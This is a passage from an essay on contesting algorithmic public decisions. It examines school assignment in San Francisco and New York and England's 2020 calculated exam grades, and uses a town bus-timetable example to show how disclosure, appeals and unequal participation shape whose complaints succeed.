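1. know that the council made a decision and could have made a different one
2. get a reason for the result, such as "your school's buses serve Park first"
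3. get the data to test that reason, in this case the travel times
4. have standing, meaning a right to complain that obliges somebody to answer
5. reach a body that can change the result in time to help her

Disclosure helps with the first three steps, but it can't give her a right of appeal or make the council rerun the search. Evidence on how people fare at each step comes from case histories, interviews and application records. The cases are school place matching in San Francisco and New York, and calculated exam grades in England. In all of them, the rules made one child's gain another child's loss, although none involved a search like the town's.

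### San Francisco's school lottery

San Francisco's Board of Education approved the school zones described earlier to replace a 2011 assignment system that is still in use. Families rank as many schools as they like. If a school has too few places, siblings of its pupils generally come first, followed by children from areas where schools have the lowest test scores. A random draw decides between children with equal priority.

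In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) investigated why this system disappointed the people it was supposed to help. They interviewed 13 parents, read 128 online posts and analysed the applications of 4,594 children due to start kindergarten in 2017. The district had promised transparency at every stage, and the procedure seemed well suited to it because the rules are explicit and families can't guarantee themselves a better place by misstating their preferences.

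Yet none of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood how school assignment worked. One said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know." Some advised other parents to list as many schools as possible, while others said that listing only two would improve the odds of getting them. The second tip is wrong, and a family that follows it may get neither school.

These parents were unusually well educated. All 12 who described their households included someone with a bachelor's degree, and nine included someone with a graduate degree. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that they heard from too few low-income, Black and Hispanic families. But if parents with graduate degrees couldn't follow the rule, publishing it probably did little for anyone else.

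Parents call the system "the lottery", and many believe it is mostly random. Robertson and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding, because chance only breaks ties. But the parents are partly right. Maxwell (2026), in *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System*, reports that some schools get hundreds of applications for a limited number of kindergarten places. At such a school, whether a child with no special priority gets a place may depend almost entirely on the tie-break.

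The application records show how differently families used the system:

| | Families with priority because of where they live | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Schools listed, on average | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Children offered their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Third-graders meeting the English standard at the school where the child enrolled | 45.0% | 57.2% |

White families listed the most schools, 16.5 on average. The rule encourages families to list every school they would accept, so long lists are probably better evidence of who had time to research schools than of strategic behaviour, which Robertson and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation. Families with priority may also have listed fewer schools because they were confident of getting their first choice.

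The system strongly favoured disadvantaged families in granting first choices. Their children still enrolled at schools with weaker results than the schools other children attended. Those results were better than at the schools in their own neighbourhoods, where an average of 31.6% of pupils met the standard. Priority at a distant school does not help a family that can't get there. One parent without a car recalled being offered a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs. An appeal arguing that the district had misapplied its rule would not have helped, because the rule had worked as designed.

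San Francisco parents who disliked their child's assigned school could enter further rounds, but some got the same school every time without explanation. Online, parents recommended going to the enrolment office repeatedly, or staying on a waiting list until ten days into the school year. Both take time, and staying on the waiting list also takes nerve. Parents could therefore take the first step and, in principle, the second. They had little information about their chances at each school, which was what they most wanted to know. The third step depended on professionals, since the application records became public only after a local journalist requested them for a story about parents gaming the system.

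A later study, *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* by Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, draws on 27 interviews in two neighbouring districts with parents and people who help them enrol. It traces several problems to the ranked list itself. Parents with less time and money find it harder to work out what to put on the list. A list also can't express every need, or a wish about the system as a whole. A mother who wants less segregated schools can rank the schools her own child might attend, but she can't use the form to object to segregation. Robertson (2020) had already argued that adding up individual preferences isn't enough to give people democratic control of an algorithm.

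Parents may also disagree about what should be corrected. Surveys and interviews in San Francisco suggest that ideas of a fair school assignment differ between socioeconomic groups. After reading the same rule, one parent could complain that a neighbour's child should have had priority, while another could say that priority should have gone to a child with a worse local school.

### Ten years to replace a rule

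Parents eventually got the system changed. In December 2018 the board voted to replace it after finding that segregation had risen since 2011. SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* lists 11 committee meetings, 12 community workshops and 4 online information sessions before the board approved zones in 2020.

The district never put the zones in place. Maxwell blames the pandemic, administrative problems and budget deficits. According to SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026), staff also found that even large zones couldn't guarantee every child a place near home unless the district moved some of its programmes.

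On 13 October 2026 the board voted five to two for a different plan. It would guarantee every family a place at a school near home and let them apply elsewhere only for citywide options such as language programmes. SFUSD (2026) says the board will take its final vote in April 2027 and the new system will start in 2028–29. A child who started kindergarten in the year of the first vote will be in high school by then. San Francisco's board had the power to change the rule, but it acted too late for the families who first complained.

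The district says it made the change because families found the lottery complicated and unpredictable, but families did not ask for this particular remedy. Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, reports a district survey with nearly 3,000 respondents. Of these, 72% said their needs would be met by an alternative that guaranteed a neighbourhood place but let families apply to any school with room. Only 48% said this of the plan the board chose, though respondents could evidently approve of both. KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026) describes the decision as going against broad parent support. Boehm (2026), in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*, found parents expecting to like the lottery's replacement even less.

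The board may have been right not to follow the survey. Members who backed the new plan argued that citywide choice favours families with the time to learn how the system works, and a survey about enrolment may well attract the same families. In August the board had asked staff to plan how to reach people who had left the district or never applied. But the new plan's opponents also spoke for disadvantaged families. In parts of the city's east and southeast, very few families list their local school first, and some parents fear that the new plan will confine children there to schools without enough staff or programmes.

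Both sides now have more information. *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) reproduces the summary of a study published on 2 November by researchers who had worked with the district since 2019. Their simulations suggest that citywide choice, with some reserved places and priority by distance, could reduce segregation more than zones would but would make assignments less predictable. No policy was best on every goal. The study came out nearly three weeks after the board set its direction but five months before the final vote, so residents can still use it.

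### New York's lottery numbers

In New York, parents assembled the missing data themselves. The city assigns places by deferred acceptance, the matching procedure described earlier, and gives each child a random number to break ties. The number is a long string of digits and letters from a to f, and lower strings come first. Because it is in base 16, a parent can turn its first two characters into a rough place in the queue. If a child's string starts with 5e, and e stands for 14, then:

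position = (5 × 16 + 14) / 256 ≈ 0.37

About 37% of children are ahead of her. Even if her parents know this, they can't judge her chances without also knowing how far down the queue each school went.

Parents obtained their children's random lottery numbers for school admission, and Marian (2023), a computer scientist, worked with parent groups to pool these with the children's application results. The pooled data clarified how the random numbers affected admissions. *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* explains that families who don't know how such a system works become frustrated and distrust its results. The stated aim of *Results from the 2023 NYC School Admission Lottery Surveys* (Marian, 2023) is to work out the odds of getting into various schools, because the results often baffle parents.

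This gave parents a reason and some data, which are the second and third steps, but it couldn't prove that the city had followed its rules. The parents who replied were volunteers, and exposing a departure from deferred acceptance can require information from every family, as the theory of auditability showed.

The city has become more open. Its website now has a page on random numbers and another on the chances of an offer, both cited in *The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (2026). Marian's work may have contributed, but the order of events doesn't prove it. A citation in *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026) shows that the surveys continued until at least 2025, so parents apparently still wanted more information than the city gave them.

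*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as undisclosed, and reports that officials justify this by citing trade secrecy and the fear that parents would game the system. The description seems out of date for the random numbers, and the fear of gaming is a weak reason to hide them. A child can't change her number, and deferred acceptance makes it safe to rank schools honestly, at least if the list is long enough. Knowing the number mainly helps a family decide whether to add schools where its chances are better.

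This disclosure helps families submit a better application before the deadline, but it doesn't help them contest the result, because a bad draw is not a mistake they can appeal. It also helps first the parents who can find the relevant page and convert a string of letters into a percentage. The city can cheaply reduce this advantage by doing the conversion for everyone.

### England's exam grades

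England's pupils got a result changed much faster. In 2020 the regulator Ofqual built the grading model that Diane Coyle discusses, which was meant to keep national grades close to those of earlier years. For a large class, it worked roughly as follows:

1. Start with the grades the school's pupils had received in that subject in recent years.
2. Raise or lower them if this year's pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams.
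3. Hand out the resulting grades in the order in which teachers had ranked the pupils.

If 10% of a school's pupils usually got the top grade, the two highest-ranked pupils in a class of 20 would get it.

Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on 13 August, the day pupils received their A-level results. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had proposed. After four days of protest, the government let pupils have their teachers' grades where these were higher.

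The report did give critics material by describing the treatment of small classes that, by Coyle's account, mostly helped private schools. A pupil with a disappointing grade could not have discovered this from her own results.

But she could tell without the report that she had lost something, by comparing her grade with her teacher's prediction or her university offer. Ofqual had also consulted the public in the spring about using schools' past results, and no comparable protest followed until pupils saw their grades. Scotland's government had abandoned its own calculated grades two days before England's results came out. The most damaging figures there were about outcomes, and showed that the adjustments had cut pass rates by about twice as much for the poorest pupils as for the richest.

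The losses therefore probably explain the size of the protest and most of its success, while disclosure made the arguments more precise. The two effects can't be properly separated, because the method and the grades came out on the same day. In July, a parliamentary committee had urged Ofqual to publish its model. If Ofqual had done so then, the public reaction would have shown whether people objected to the rule before anyone knew who would lose by it.

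Formal appeals were of little use because pupils could not appeal for themselves and their schools could do so only on narrow grounds. Political pressure worked instead, partly because the government could satisfy nearly everyone by relaxing one constraint, the requirement that national grades match earlier years. Once it was relaxed, one pupil's grade could rise without another's falling. The share of A-level entries awarded one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to almost two-fifths. Universities had to find room for more students than they had planned for, and later applicants faced more competition for places.

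The town has no equally painless option, because giving Hill School an earlier slot would mean either giving Park a late one or raising the cap.

### Who has time to complain?

In *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews*, Garg (2025) asks whether offering people a choice is worthwhile, considering who takes part. Garg's case studies of complex democratic procedures, systems that rely on residents' reports, and school matching suggest that better-off people can more easily spare the time and handle the paperwork. San Francisco's school lists fit this pattern, as did the crowd in the photograph of Boston's protest.

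The five steps can turn modest differences between families into large ones. In an invented example, a well-off family has a 90% chance of getting through each step and a poorer family has a 60% chance, and success at one step doesn't affect the next. Their chances of completing all five steps are about 59% and 8%. Suppose a good disclosure makes the first three steps certain for anyone who uses it. If both families use it, their chances rise to 81% and 36%, but if only the well-off family does, the poorer family's chance stays at 8% and the gap between them widens.

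| | Well-off family succeeds | Poorer family succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% | 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% | 51 points |
| Both families use the disclosure | 0.9² = 81% | 0.6² = 36% | 45 points |
| Only the well-off family uses it | 0.9² = 81% | 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% | 73 points |

A disclosure that reaches everyone more than quadruples the poorer family's chances and slightly narrows the gap with the well-off family, but the same web page widens that gap considerably if only well-off families read it. Even if everyone reads it, the poorer family remains far behind because disclosure doesn't change the last two steps.

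Complaints are a poor guide to which groups think a decision is unfair. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, surveyed parents about ways of allocating help in schools. Parents rated algorithms as fairer than traditional methods, and the differences between racial groups followed no consistent pattern. If one group complains much more than another about an algorithm, it may have more time or more confidence that someone will listen, rather than a lower opinion of the algorithm's fairness.

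### Whose protest should succeed?

One view is that disclosure is meant to make successful protests possible, because a public body has no right to keep a bad decision that it can keep only by hiding how it works. People who complain can also help those who don't. For example, the tutor who caught Boston's admissions error helped dozens of students, most of whom had presumably never checked.

The opposing view is that protest protects people who already do well. The best example is Boston, which withdrew its new start times and kept the old timetable, with its racial gap in early starts. Officials who expect such protests may avoid any plan that takes something from articulate families, however many others it would help. San Francisco's board members made a similar argument about citywide choice, although some of the parents they hoped to help disagreed with them.

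Each view is right about some protests, depending mainly on how the council responds. If Hill's parents prove that the travel times are wrong, the council should correct the figures whoever the parents are, because a timetable based on accurate figures is better for the town. If they only complain loudly and the council gives them the earlier slot, Park's families are worse off without having had a say. The council can show this by answering each complaint with an explanation of how granting it would affect everyone else, as in the earlier comparison of Hill and Park. If it told only the complainants, Park's families would not find out until their own start time changed.

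Weighting can correct some of the imbalance in a survey, as Winston-Salem's adjustment for race did. It works badly when few people in a group reply. If five replies represent 150 families, each counts for 30, and one unusual reply can shift the result. Weighting also makes no sense for a claim of error. If one parent shows that a bus takes 40 minutes instead of 25, she is right regardless of how many people agree with her.

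Outreach deals with the earlier steps. San Francisco's board wants to hear from families who never applied, and no correction to a list of applicants could supply their views. Some families already rely on intermediaries. *Designing for Reliability in Algorithmic Systems* (Robertson, 2023) includes interviews with four parent advocates, who each serve particular groups of families. Such an advocate could pass on information, as the parent-teacher president in the BoundarEase study did, and also take parents' complaints back to the council.

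For the later steps, Robertson and colleagues recommend appeals that demand little of families and put the needs of those with fewer resources first. In the town, a parent might appeal by phone, in her own language, outside working hours. To find mistakes without relying on appeals, the council could also compare a random sample of bus journeys with the model each term, including at schools where nobody has complained. These remedies are sensible but untested, and a council that tried them should record who appeals and who wins, by income and race, before and after the change.

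When a challenge succeeds, the council can also apply the correction to people who did not complain. If a complaint from Hill exposes a wrong travel time, officials should check the times for every school, rerun the search and write to each family whose start time would change. Some of those families will be at Park, and they should have the same chance to object before the new timetable takes effect.
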